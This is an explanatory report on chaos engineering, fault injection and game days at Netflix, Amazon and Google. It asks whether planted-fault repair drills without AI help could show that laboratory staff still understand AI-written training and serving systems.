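# Fault Injection and Game Days as Tests of Whether People Can Repair AI Systems

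## Repair drills and full rebuilds

Fault injection means deliberately putting a known fault into a system, for example by switching off a server or entering a wrong setting, to see whether the service keeps running. Chaos engineering does this through controlled experiments, often on live systems. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which staff respond to a deliberately caused or simulated failure as if it were real. Amazon started its game days in 2003 and Google began a similar programme, DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in 2006, according to the encyclopedia-style history *Chaos engineering*.

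Engineers developed these exercises for software that people had written. At leading AI laboratories, AI models now write most of the new code, so it is unclear whether the staff could keep their systems running without AI. The most direct test would be to have people rebuild the whole system by hand, but that would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to break one part of the system, take the AI tools away and see whether people can fix it. However, it is hard to know how much a successful fix proves.

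### How much of the code AI writes

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines that reached production and could be traced to Claude. The remainder includes some code from automatic generators, so people wrote less than 20% by hand. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's amended filing for its share offering. "Contributions" may not mean merged lines, so the two figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

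Google's share is a little lower. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then review. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) dates the 75% figure to April 2026 and also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, a much smaller share than Google's even though it includes code that AI only assisted.

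Company claims about how much code AI writes deserve some care. When Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the average across the company was more like 50%. That estimate is now out of date, and some individuals have stopped writing code. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny as saying that he had shipped 49 code changes in two days, all written by Claude.

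Engineers may still understand code they didn't write, since they direct the work and review the results. But there is far more of it to understand. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic's engineers and researchers also reported in a survey that they use Claude most often to fix code errors and learn about the codebase, both skills they would need for a repair without AI.

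Evidence on whether the skills are fading is mixed. The tianpan.co blog post *Comprehension Debt* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz and those without scored 67%, with the widest gap in debugging. However, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) found that developers use the debugger less when they work with AI but report finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. That is their own impression, and it covers work with the AI still available.

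The case for testing people without AI rests on the times when a company has no working AI that it trusts. At other times, its staff may not need to understand the code. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) suggests that AI workflows could let software be updated "without knowledge of the internals or functionality of the code." A laboratory's own assistant runs on a serving system, so an outage there could take away the tool that engineers would use to repair that system. A rival's model might fill the gap, but it would help less if the staff had come to suspect AI-written code in general and wanted to check it themselves.

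### Training systems, serving systems and their faults

A training system is the hardware, software and data that produce a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. For a language model, most of the work is a loop:

1. The software draws a batch of text from the data and spreads the work over many chips.
2. The model predicts each next piece of text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were.
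3. The software calculates how to adjust each weight to make the error smaller.
4. It applies the adjustments and draws the next batch.

The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one bad chip or slow connection can hold up thousands of others. A large run can last for weeks or months. The system therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else it needs to resume, such as its place in the data. After a crash, engineers restart from the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

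A serving system is the hardware and software that run a finished model for its users. It loads the weights onto chips, distributes incoming requests among copies of the model, generates each answer piece by piece and sends it back. Serving doesn't change the weights. If a serving system stops answering, users notice within seconds, whereas a defect in training may only show up weeks later, as a model that is worse than it should be.

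A fault is a defect, such as a wrong setting, a bad chip or a line of incorrect code. A failure is the visible bad result. In a case Anthropic describes, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. The crashes were the failure, and the fault was in one obscure debugging setting. An engineer pointed Claude at the incident with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated the cause, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days of work the company would normally expect.

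Unlike a crash, a silent fault degrades results without raising an error or stopping the system. Suppose the data software feeds the model one tenth of the text twice and skips another tenth. Training continues and the measured error keeps falling, but the finished model is somewhat worse for no obvious reason. The checks that should catch such faults can also fail silently. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an audit that stopped running without anyone receiving a warning, and backup monitors that never established whether a usable backup existed. If a training system had the same fault, a team could believe it had months of good checkpoints and discover otherwise only when it needed one.

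### The two tests

In a full rebuild, people recreate a whole working system without AI help. For a training system, they would have to write the software that prepares the data, the training loop and the code that divides the work among the chips, then run it all to show that it works. The new code must do the same job as the old code, but it need not match it line by line. If the team succeeds, that is direct evidence that these people can build such a system unaided.

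A full rebuild without AI would take a great deal of staff time. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI at all. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Even so, a team without AI would work at a fraction of its usual speed, and on a system that AI had helped make larger. Some of what AI has added may take more human labour to redo than is reasonable. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

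A full rebuild also takes computing time. The only way to test a rebuilt training system is to train a model on it, and during the test the chips are not available for research or for customers. Laboratories value those chips highly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Training a small model would take less computing time, but it would miss the problems that only appear when thousands of chips work together. A rebuild would also delay the laboratory's next model, because the engineers best placed to do the rebuild are the ones the laboratory most wants working on that model.

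A repair drill, as the term is used here, is a much more modest test in which people must diagnose and fix a planted fault without AI help. An organiser could take the debugging flag from Anthropic's incident, set it again on a separate test cluster, and give the crashing jobs to a few engineers. They would have logs, documentation and their ordinary tools, but not Claude. Going by Anthropic's own estimate of the normal effort, they would need a few days. The organiser planted the fault and so knows the right answer from the start, and can repeat the drill with a different fault or team.

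There is also reason to think that repairs draw on real understanding. Diagnosis takes up 40 to 60% of repair time in an outage, according to tianpan.co. The change that fixes the problem is often small. An engineer who has to trace a crash back through unfamiliar code must form some picture of how the code works.

A drill covers only the part of the system around the planted fault. Engineers who can track down a bad flag might not know how the software divides a model among chips, and a rebuild would quickly expose that. To cover the same ground with drills, a laboratory would need many of them, as well as somebody who understood the system well enough to choose the faults. A single drill takes few resources, but it is less clear how much drills would save as a substitute test, meaning a test that takes fewer resources and is used in place of one that measures the ability of interest more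 directly.

### Recovery, repair and understanding

Whether a drill could substitute also depends on what it measures. The same planted fault can test the machines, people's ability to restore service, or their understanding of why the system works. Success at one is fairly weak evidence of success at the others.

Most chaos engineering tests the machines. Netflix, which pioneered it, built tools that inject faults automatically, and the usual aim is for the service to keep running without human intervention. The founding principles tell engineers to define the system's normal state by a measurable quantity, introduce realistic events, experiment on the live system and automate the experiments so that they run continuously. For a video service, the quantity might be the number of streams that start each second. That number can stay normal even when nobody on the staff understands why. In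 *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 practitioner sources and found that only 10 discussed the human side, such as communication between teams. Some of those 10 described regular game days as a way to see how teams respond to unexpected events. The title of *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) indicates that the same machine-centred approach has reached AI hardware and software.

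Restoring service is a human skill, but it may take very little understanding. In the debugging flag case, engineers could perhaps have undone the upgrade and got the jobs running again, which is often the right thing to do during an outage. They would have passed any test that measured only the time until the jobs were running, without knowing about the flag.

To test understanding, an organiser has to ask for more than a working system. People who understand why a system works can explain what caused the failure and predict what would happen if someone changed a related part. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of how software developers work with AI, asked participants to explain their work. After working on a bug, they had ten minutes to write a postmortem describing the bug, how they diagnosed it and how to prevent another. After the first participant had an AI tool draft the postmortem,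 the researchers told everyone else to write theirs without AI, so that they would think about their answers and fully understand them. The researchers did not analyse the postmortems, so the study has no results from this step.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) makes a similar point about education: students can now produce working code without necessarily understanding it, so assessment may need to look at understanding as well as output. Engineers in that study were already less confident that colleagues understood their own code when they knew AI had done much of the work.

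### Existing proposals

There is no known published example of anyone proposing or running a repair drill without AI help to measure how well people understand an AI-built training or serving system, though several proposals come close.

Great Circle (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on handling outages, argues that AI-written code leaves teams with a shallower knowledge of their own systems. It distinguishes knowing code well enough for normal development from knowing it well enough to reason about its failures at 3 a.m. It recommends regular disaster role-play, perhaps in the last ten minutes of a weekly meeting, modeled on Google's "Wheel of Misfortune" exercise. The role-play is meant as practice, and Great Circle doesn't suggest scoring it or taking the AI away.

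You On AI Field Guide's *Chaos Engineering* proposes "cognitive chaos", which means removing AI tools for scheduled periods to test whether a team can still function. It separately suggests inserting deliberate errors into AI-generated code to see whether reviewers catch them. Together, the two exercises would be close to a repair drill, but the guide offers them as ideas and reports no trial of either.

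*Agents That Teach* (2026) notes that people in aviation and medicine have proposed simulation training and minimum amounts of unaided practice to stop AI from eroding skills. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a small trial of this sort at a radiation oncology clinic whose staff used an AI planning tool. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, the specialists who plan how to deliver radiation to a tumour, to make a plan from scratch without the tool. They managed, but took longer than they used to, and one reported having "unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart."

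The exercise was informal, with very few people and no planted fault. It amounted to a small rebuild, which is feasible when people only have to rebuild a single treatment plan.

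## Chaos Monkey and automated fault injection

Chaos Monkey is a program Netflix wrote to switch off its own servers at random while customers are using them. Much of later chaos engineering grew out of it, including controlled experiments that AI systems can now run from start to finish. Chaos Monkey's record is impressive, but it consists mostly of cases where people did not have to do anything.

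### How Chaos Monkey works

In August 2008 a corrupted database stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days. Netflix later explained in *Completing the Netflix Cloud Migration* that it decided then to stop relying on single points of failure, and it began moving to computers rented from Amazon. It now had many ordinary machines instead of a few critical ones, but each was more likely to disappear. In Lori Cameron's article for the IEEE Computer Society, Netflix engineers recall "scrambling in the middle of the night to restore the service" when that happened.

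Each rented machine is called an instance, or virtual machine, and is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Chaos Monkey handles instances in groups, such as all those that run one application. The procedure below comes from Netflix's documentation, except for the last step, which comes from ITPro's *Netflix lets Chaos Monkey run riot on AWS virtual machines*.

1. Every weekday, the program flips a weighted coin for each group.
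2. If the coin comes up heads, it schedules a termination for a random time between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m.
3. It picks one instance from the group at random and shuts it down.
4. Amazon's scaling software should notice the loss and start an identical replacement.

The engineers who own an application choose μ, the average number of working days between terminations. Each group of instances then has a 1/μ chance of a termination on any working day. The default is two days, according to Netflix's *Configuring behavior via Spinnaker*, so each group has an even chance of a termination every day and a 1 in 32 chance of getting through a five-day week without one. Engineers can exempt parts of their systems.

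Netflix deliberately ran Chaos Monkey during working hours, so that engineers could stand by as it terminated instances, find the weaknesses and build automatic recovery for them. In a 2011 post, *The Netflix Simian Army*, the company compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon, so that you know you can cope with a flat on the motorway at night. The analogy is a little misleading, because the driver is practising a repair, while Netflix wanted to stop needing one. It hoped nobody would notice when an instance died at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

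*The Antifragile Organization*, an article on Netflix's methods, also distinguishes game days, which it likens to fire drills, from Chaos Monkey, which should make the loss of a machine a "nonevent". The program can email a service's owners whenever it terminates one of their instances, but most owners leave the emails off. By August 2012 it had terminated over 65,000 instances in live and test systems, and Netflix wrote that "Most of the time nobody notices" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2012).

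### Losing a zone or a region

Netflix later built a family of such tools, called the Simian Army. Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into zones, which are data centres meant to be isolated from one another. One of the tools, Chaos Gorilla, simulates the loss of a zone, either by terminating every instance in it or by cutting the zone off from the network while its instances keep running. Engineers ran it by hand at first because Netflix was still developing the software to rebalance the load afterwards.

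Chaos Kong simulates the failure of an entire Amazon region. Netflix can't switch off a region, so its engineers redirect all of that region's customers to the others. They were running this exercise monthly by the time they wrote *Chaos Engineering*, the paper that set out the field's principles.

Latency Monkey slowed down messages between services to imitate a machine that is unhealthy but still working. *The Antifragile Organization* rates this kind of fault as harder to detect and survive than a dead machine. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalled that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he joined the company's chaos team, and that Latency Monkey was "too dangerous."

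The tools proved useful in 2014, when Amazon had to reboot about a tenth of its servers to fix a security flaw. The reboot hit 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 Cassandra nodes, the machines that hold one of its databases. InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014) reports that 22 of them did not come back online. Netflix's software detected and replaced them "with minimal human intervention", and the service had no downtime. Netflix had begun running Chaos Monkey on that database a year earlier. It also keeps three copies of all the data there, so a new node can copy its data from other nodes.

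### The steady-state experiment

Random terminations can reveal that something breaks, but small effects are easy to miss because a busy service fluctuates anyway. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), the Netflix paper mentioned above, therefore describes fault injection as a controlled experiment. Engineers predict that the system's steady state, its measured normal behaviour, will hold in two groups of users. They then inject a realistic fault for only one group and look for a difference that would disprove the prediction.

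The measure should reflect what users experience. Netflix's main measure, the number of streams started, varies predictably over the day, and the company treats finer measures such as processor load as supporting evidence. Its engineers limit the damage by including only a small percentage of users, and may stop an experiment early if the finer measures look wrong, even if the main one stays normal. Hochstein's slides describe further safeguards in a later Netflix platform: an automatic stop within five minutes, experiments only in business hours, and a cap on how many run at once.

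Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and a separate service stores their past conversations. The chatbot should still answer new questions if that service goes down. Normally, 99.5% of questions get a full answer within ten seconds. The engineers pick two groups of 10,000 users each, block every call to the history service for one group, and set the experiment to stop if that share differs between the groups by more than two percentage points.

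| After two minutes (invented figures) | Control group | Group with the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions asked | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Answered within ten seconds | 3,980 | 3,800 |
| Share | 99.5% | 95.0% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 points here, so the prediction was wrong, and the experiment stops. Users have lost 180 answers. If the engineers had blocked the service for all million users, they would have lost about 18,000 in the same two minutes. The engineers find that the chatbot waits far too long for the history service before giving up. They shorten the wait and repeat the experiment, and this time both groups get 99.5%.

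Basiri and colleagues want such experiments to run on the live system, because no test copy reproduces it fully, but many practitioners are less keen. Fossati and colleagues reviewed 50 practitioner sources and found that only 16 discuss running experiments in production as a concept of the field, while several recommend a realistic test environment instead. The review is more reliable on what people advise than on what works, because 32 of the sources come from the websites of companies that sell products.

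### What success shows about the staff

The second run of the chatbot experiment counts as a success because nobody has to do anything, and the same is true of all the terminations that nobody at Netflix noticed. A company whose engineers had all just left could have the same perfect record as one whose engineers understood all of their code, at least until something broke that the automation couldn't handle. Automation that works this well may also leave staff with less practice.

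Chaos Monkey usually shuts down a machine, a fault that can be fixed without diagnosis by starting another one. Replacing a machine doesn't fix an incorrect line of code, because the replacement runs the same code. A laboratory's training system could therefore recover from failed chips for months even if nobody on the staff could find a mistake in how the system prepares its data.

A perfect record shows that whoever designed the system anticipated the fault and built a way around it. But they may have done so years ago, and if an AI model wrote the recovery code, much of the credit belongs to the model.

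Predicting what the fault will do draws on people's understanding more than any other part of the experiment. An engineer who expects the chatbot to keep working, and can explain why, has an idea of how its parts depend on one another, and the experiment tests that idea. Some of the practitioners in Fossati and colleagues' review recommend agreeing on the prediction in advance, and one suggests involving everyone who works on the system. That is good practice, but a shared prediction hides who knew the answer. To measure understanding, an organiser could have each engineer write down a separate prediction, with reasons, before the fault is injected. This would test people even when the system recovers by itself.

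### Hochstein's criticism, and a reply

Hochstein, who wrote the second version of Chaos Monkey, is probably the best-placed critic of these tools. In the InfoQ podcast *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, he argues that they can't reproduce how large systems fail. A chaos experiment typically injects one fault at a time, whereas real incidents come from several things going wrong together. He has never seen anyone try to inject several faults at once, and he says there are too many combinations to cover. With 100 possible faults, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

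Hochstein thinks Chaos Monkey was useful mainly before anyone switched it on, because it forced engineers to design services that could lose any machine at any time. A team that refuses an experiment because it knows the system will break has already found its problem. Once the team has fixed the design, the tool mostly checks that nobody has undone the fix. According to Hochstein's slides, Chaos Monkey had already exposed the weaknesses it could find by the time he arrived at Netflix.

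Hochstein also conjectures that large failures in already reliable systems come either from someone's attempt to deal with a smaller incident or from a safety mechanism that interacts unexpectedly with the rest of the system. If he is right about the first, human repair is itself a major source of outages. An experiment in which nobody has to act will not reveal that risk, but exercises for staff might, because participants can make the problem worse.

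Supporters of chaos engineering can reply that failed experiments teach people things they would not otherwise learn. Cameron's article describes a Netflix server that kept part of the company's network configuration in sync and had settings somebody had patched by hand. When Chaos Monkey terminated it, Amazon supplied a new server without the patches, which caused an incident. The engineers learned that they had depended on a machine nobody could recreate automatically. Hochstein's slides add that the information his team gathered to design experiments, such as which services call which, had the unplanned benefit of helping the people who owned those services.

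This reply seems right, but it offers only limited evidence of repair ability. The people who investigate a failed experiment learn from it, but the failure doesn't show how many others do. At reviews of real incidents, Hochstein invites everyone to post what they have learned in a shared chat channel, and very few do, although attendance is good. Experiments also fail less often as a system improves, so a team with an excellent record gets fewer of these lessons.

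### Experiments that AI runs

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) reports that Netflix spent about three years building a platform to automate experiments on its live service, with a team of one to four engineers. The platform could generate experiments from rules of thumb, but Hochstein noted that people still had to interpret the results, confirm that a weakness was real and explain it to the service's owners.

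Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025), in *ChaosEater*, used language models to automate the whole cycle. Their system works on software that runs under Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts and manages services according to configuration files. The models read those files, choose measures of normal behaviour and write scripts to check them. They then invent a plausible emergency, such as a Black Friday rush, and plan faults to imitate it, which an existing tool injects. If any check fails, the models diagnose the cause, rewrite the configuration and repeat the experiment until every check passes.

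The researchers tested ChaosEater on two systems, each with a known weakness. In a small web server, they had set a component not to restart after a crash. In a demonstration online shop with 29 configuration files, they left only one copy of the component that serves the shop's pages, so losing that copy would take the shop down. ChaosEater corrected the first weakness in all five runs and the second in four out of five. In the remaining run, it completed a valid experiment but changed nothing. Runs that ended in a correction cost an average of $0.21 and took 11 minutes for the web server, compared with $0.84 and 25 minutes for the shop.

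That is close to a repair drill that tests an AI rather than a person. The two case studies were small and used simple configuration faults, so they don't show that such a system could maintain something as complicated as a laboratory's training software. But the system used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models would probably do better. The study does show that an AI can carry out every step without people, including the prediction, which in Netflix's version required somebody to think about how the system worked.

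Uber has gone further on a live product. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model operates Uber's apps as a customer would, for instance by requesting a trip, while another program injects faults into the services behind them. The faults affect only test requests, not those of real customers, and each test has a control run without the fault. Uber has run more than 180,000 of these tests since early 2024 and found 23 weaknesses, 12 of them severe enough to stop people from completing trips or orders. About 70% were hidden dependencies, where a supposedly non-critical service could disrupt a critical one. Automated experiments can therefore still reveal surprises like Netflix's hand-patched server.

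Uber has automated the diagnosis of these problems, which used to take the full attention of senior engineers with at least four years at the company. No more than 10 or 15 people there knew enough to do it, and Uber automated the work partly to "future-proof" itself in case they left. The software's first suggestion is right only half the time, but the cause is among its top five in 88% of cases. Engineers without expert knowledge say they can now find a cause in under five minutes, which used to take an expert several hours.

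This sensibly protects Uber against losing its experts, but it also means that fewer people need the knowledge that a repair drill without AI would measure. The engineer responsible for a lasting fix still needs it, because finding one may require reviewing tens or hundreds of calls between services, many of which belong to other teams. The median weakness took 64 days to resolve, partly for that reason and partly because teams put off problems that had not yet hurt customers.

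## Game days and Google's DiRT exercises

A game day gives people a failure and tests how they respond, whereas Chaos Monkey works best when nobody has to do anything. Of the established practices, game days are the closest to a repair drill. Google's version bars the people who know a system best from taking part, a rule that carries over easily to AI. The exercises have exposed a great many problems, but mostly in procedures, access and communication. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone could find an unfamiliar fault in the code.

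### Amazon's GameDay

Jesse Robbins, who designed Amazon's GameDay in the early 2000s, had trained as a firefighter and held the official title Master of Disaster. *Learning to Embrace Failure* (Robbins, Krishnan and colleagues, 2012) discusses how such exercises worked at Amazon and Google. Robbins learned from the fire service that people become competent only through regular drills, so a single exercise isn't enough.

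Preparation began months ahead, with briefings for the whole company. Staff learned the scale of the coming disaster, such as the destruction of a data centre, but not which one it would hit or exactly when. Robbins expected them to use the time to remove all the single points of failure they could find, meaning parts whose loss would stop everything else. Much of the benefit therefore came before anybody switched anything off, and Hochstein thinks the same is true of Chaos Monkey.

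Robbins's team then cut the power to a real facility without further warning and let its systems fail. Engineers received a normal incident notice, perhaps that certain servers had stopped responding, and followed their usual procedures. For one exercise, Robbins scripted a fire minute by minute, based on a full-scale fire response. His team posed as facilities staff and phoned the operations engineers with updates.

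He wanted realism because a power cut exposes things that might never come up in a discussion, such as the spare machines that some administrators keep to themselves for emergencies. It also exposes latent defects, which only appear once something else has failed. Some exercises disabled the monitoring tools that should have alerted the engineers. These surprises make an exercise more valuable but harder to interpret, because the team may spend its time on a fault that the organisers neither planted nor understand.

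According to USENIX's *GameDay*, Robbins advised beginners to start with small failures announced in advance, and to work up to switching off whatever everyone is most afraid to lose. Advance notice is sensible if the goal is a more reliable system, but it is less useful for measurement, because a team that has had months to prepare will probably do better than it would on an ordinary night.

### The DiRT cycle

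DiRT began with role-play among Google's site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. By 2012 it had become a company-wide event, run by Kripa Krishnan. As Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, and Robbins and colleagues describe it, the cycle went roughly like this:

1. Staff get three or four months' notice that the exercise will fall in a particular week or month.
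2. Teams write tests, and a technical team designs the largest ones and reviews the rest. Every test needs a plan to revert it, in other words to undo whatever the organisers have done.
3. The disruption runs around the clock for 72 to 96 hours. One set of engineers responds, while another set, the proctors, monitors the test and follows the responders' messages.
4. A command centre, staffed largely by technical experts, keeps track of all the tests. If one gets out of hand, the experts revert it or fix the problem.
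5. Everyone files a bug report for each broken thing they find, including broken procedures.
6. The organisers spend a couple of weeks turning the reports into a prioritised list of fixes.
7. In later exercises, they repeat the test until the problem has gone.

The disruptions ranged from corrupting stored data to powering down a whole data centre. The biggest problems usually appeared on the first day. By the third day people were exhausted, which Krishnan considers an important part of the test, because in a real emergency there might be nobody to take over at the end of a shift.

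Many tests are much smaller. In one Google engineer's fictionalised account, a proctor phones him and asks him to restore a database from its backup. He follows the written procedure and discovers that one command now needs extra settings and that the database has outgrown the temporary space for the restore. The proctor files a bug report for each problem, and the engineer completes the restore. He has shown that he can follow instructions and notice when they are out of date, which takes some understanding but not necessarily much knowledge of how the database works.

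Teams can exempt a service that they already know would fail a test, which Google calls "prefailing", since causing that outage would teach them little. A team that is certain its service would survive still has to take the test, because there is no "prepassing". This seems right, since misplaced certainty is something the exercise should catch. But a pass rate that leaves out prefailed services overstates how many services would survive. If 20 of 100 services prefail and 76 of the remaining 80 pass, the pass rate is 95% among the services tested and 76% overall. Krishnan later told Network Computing, a trade publication, that hardly any applications still needed an exemption.

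Google also limits how long a test can last. Treynor (2020), in *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*, explains that the company uses spare computing capacity and stops the test if engineers can't find the fix before it needs the capacity back. This protects users, but tests of the hardest faults, which would reveal most about the limits of people's ability, are then the most likely to end without a repair.

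### Leaving out the experts

DiRT explicitly prevents critical staff, subject experts and leaders from taking part. This shows whether other engineers can repair a system without the person who designed it, which the company would not learn if the designer made the repair. Some tests put an entire team out of contact for 72 hours, so that other teams have to work without it.

The loss of an expert is a realistic fault to inject. Nygard (2018) points out in *Release It!, 2nd Edition* that people fall ill and sometimes quit without notice. Rensin (2019) says in *Chaos Engineering for People Systems* that ordinary holidays are a poor test of a sudden loss, because responsible people prepare for them by writing notes and warning their colleagues.

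Rensin, a Google engineering director, used a simpler exercise with his own teams. Once a week, the team randomly picked a member to stay in the office but answer no work questions for a day. If the absence became too disruptive, a proctor could call the person back, and the team had found knowledge that only one person held. Eventually, Rensin's absence made almost no difference when he was picked, so he chose a successor and moved to another part of the business.

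In another of his exercises, which lasted five working days, a random fifth of the team had to wait at least an hour before responding to anything. He warns that teams trying this for the first time will be lucky to last two days. Engineers who lost an AI assistant they rely on for debugging might also struggle to last that long.

Google also teaches a class called "Reverse Engineering a Production Service (without help from its owners)". *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter in the first edition of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes a fictional scenario in which everyone responsible for Google News has gone on a cruise of the Bermuda Triangle and nobody has heard from them for 30 days. The students must work out how the service runs so that they can take it over. They trace a request from a web browser through Google's machines and draw a diagram as they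 go. Halfway through, the instructors challenge them to find another place where traffic enters, which shows that their first assumption was too narrow.

Afterwards, each student draws a similar diagram of a system they will be responsible for and presents it to a senior engineer. This may measure understanding better than most repairs do, because nothing has broken and the students can't pass by restarting a machine or undoing the last change. It requires a senior engineer who can recognise a wrong diagram, although Google notes that the senior engineers often learn something too, because the systems change so quickly.

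An AI model that wrote most of a system and answers most questions about it is an expert in the same sense, so a laboratory could leave it out of an exercise for the same reason. But Google's experts still design the tests, judge the results and rescue an exercise that goes wrong. If only the AI understood a system, nobody could do those jobs without it. The laboratory would also have to leave out its best engineers, or it might learn only that one person could still repair the system.

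### What the exercises exposed

In one of the larger DiRT exercises, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers took down a data centre that housed internal systems. Some teams moved their services onto their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the Mountain View campus. Losing the data centre also broke the login systems in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

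Offices elsewhere had people with the expertise to take over, but sending them the alerts required a configuration change that depended on a system the earthquake had affected. An approvals system survived but was useless, because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change who was allowed to approve things.

In the first DiRT exercise, exactly one person could find the emergency communications plan and join the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the phone bridge could hold only 40 callers. On another call somebody put the conference on hold, and nobody could remove the caller or stop the hold music. The large improvement between the first two drills shows that people had learned where this plan was, but they might have done no better with a different document.

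A simulated power cut had a similar result. Staff at a data centre needed a large amount of diesel for the generators and didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they turned to an employee who offered to put a six-digit sum on his personal credit card. That was resourceful and would have kept the generators running, but a score based only on whether the power stayed on would have hidden the gap in their knowledge.

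Few of these discoveries concern how well anyone understood a system's inner workings. An AI laboratory's first drills would probably expose similar problems. The organisers would need to fix them before they could measure understanding, because engineers who know the training code well can still fail a drill if they can't log in.

The example closest to a difficult repair was accidental. Google turned off a data centre, and many of the machines there would not come back online, even after engineers cut and restored their power. A machine needs a network address before it can communicate, and DHCP, the service that lends out these addresses, had run out. Krishnan counts this among the "silly stuff" that tests tend to reveal, and the cause does sound trivial once you know it, but Google's engineers took a full night and a day to find it.

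Other exercises revealed unknown dependencies. Cutting a network in São Paulo, for example, broke links in Mexico. Krishnan says that hundreds of services generate a thousand issues and Google closes 80 to 85% of those from each exercise, which would leave 150 to 200 open. She doesn't say how long the fixes take or whether the remaining issues are the hardest. The closure rate measures Google's follow-up rather than the participants' performance.

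Retests come closer to measuring performance. In the exercise before the 2012 discussion, Google repeated some tests that had caused serious failures two or three years earlier, and staff resolved them "effortlessly". But Google had improved the systems since then, and some participants may have remembered the answers, so it is hard to tell how much the staff had improved at repairs in general.

### The Wheel of Misfortune

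The easiest kind of game day to run is a role-play that doesn't break any real systems. Google's engineers call theirs the "Wheel of Misfortune" or "Walk the Plank", and ideally hold it every week. A game master prepares a scenario, often from a real past outage, and picks two engineers to act as the on-call team. They sit at the front of the room, and the game master tells them that an alert has come in. They say what they would check or change, and the game master describes what they would see, such as the shape of a graph. If they ask another team for help, the game master plays that team too.

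The two engineers have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause while their colleagues watch. The game master may steer them away from a false lead or add urgency, for instance by announcing that the company is losing money quickly. Barry, a Google engineer who has given a talk on these exercises, emphasizes matching the level of stress to the trainee. If ten people attend for an hour, the session takes ten hours of staff time, plus preparation.

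Because the engineers have to explain each step aloud, the role-play reveals more about their understanding than a test that records only when service returned. But it is only as accurate as the game master's knowledge. If an AI wrote the system and the game master misunderstands how it works, the engineers could lose for giving the right answer. Role-play also can't reveal an unknown fault, because the answers aren't checked against a real system.

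Google goes further and recommends that new engineers repair real systems before they take responsibility for one. The team borrows a copy of a service that customers aren't using and sends it artificial traffic. Proctors then make a change that alters its behaviour, and the newcomers must find the difference, work out its cause and repair the system. The chapter doesn't ban AI coding assistants because it predates them. It presents the exercise as training and gives no results.

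The Google Search team runs a similar exercise every quarter called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Before each round of damage, the organisers ask participants to predict how the system will react and why. The group then compares the predictions with what happens. The exercise regularly finds new bugs, because the systems don't always degrade as gracefully as the engineers expect.

Other organisations have run shorter exercises on real systems. O'Reilly's *Real Breaking* describes one that lasted four to five hours, in which the organisers cut off access to copies of a database and simulated full disks. To imitate human error, they suggest skipping a step of a procedure, such as starting to copy the data to another machine, and saying that you did it. The fault could then go unnoticed until somebody needs the copy. The organisers told the exhausted staff that the exercise was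 over, then decided among themselves to test the fallback systems too.

### Costs and accidents

DiRT takes hundreds of engineers and operations staff several days. If 300 people each spent three working days on it, that would total 900 days, or about four years of one person's work, not counting time spent on fixes. Krishnan also reports considerable disruption to other work, accidental outages and in some cases lost revenue, though she doesn't say how much. Some operations teams initially objected that they already tested their systems continuously and saw no advantage in a large exercise.

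The exercises can also interfere with the response to a real emergency. During one exercise, Google discovered that the facility it had taken down housed its paging system, which alerts engineers to problems. Alerts piled up without reaching anyone. When the organisers undid the test, engineers received thousands of alerts at once and couldn't tell the real ones from the simulated ones.

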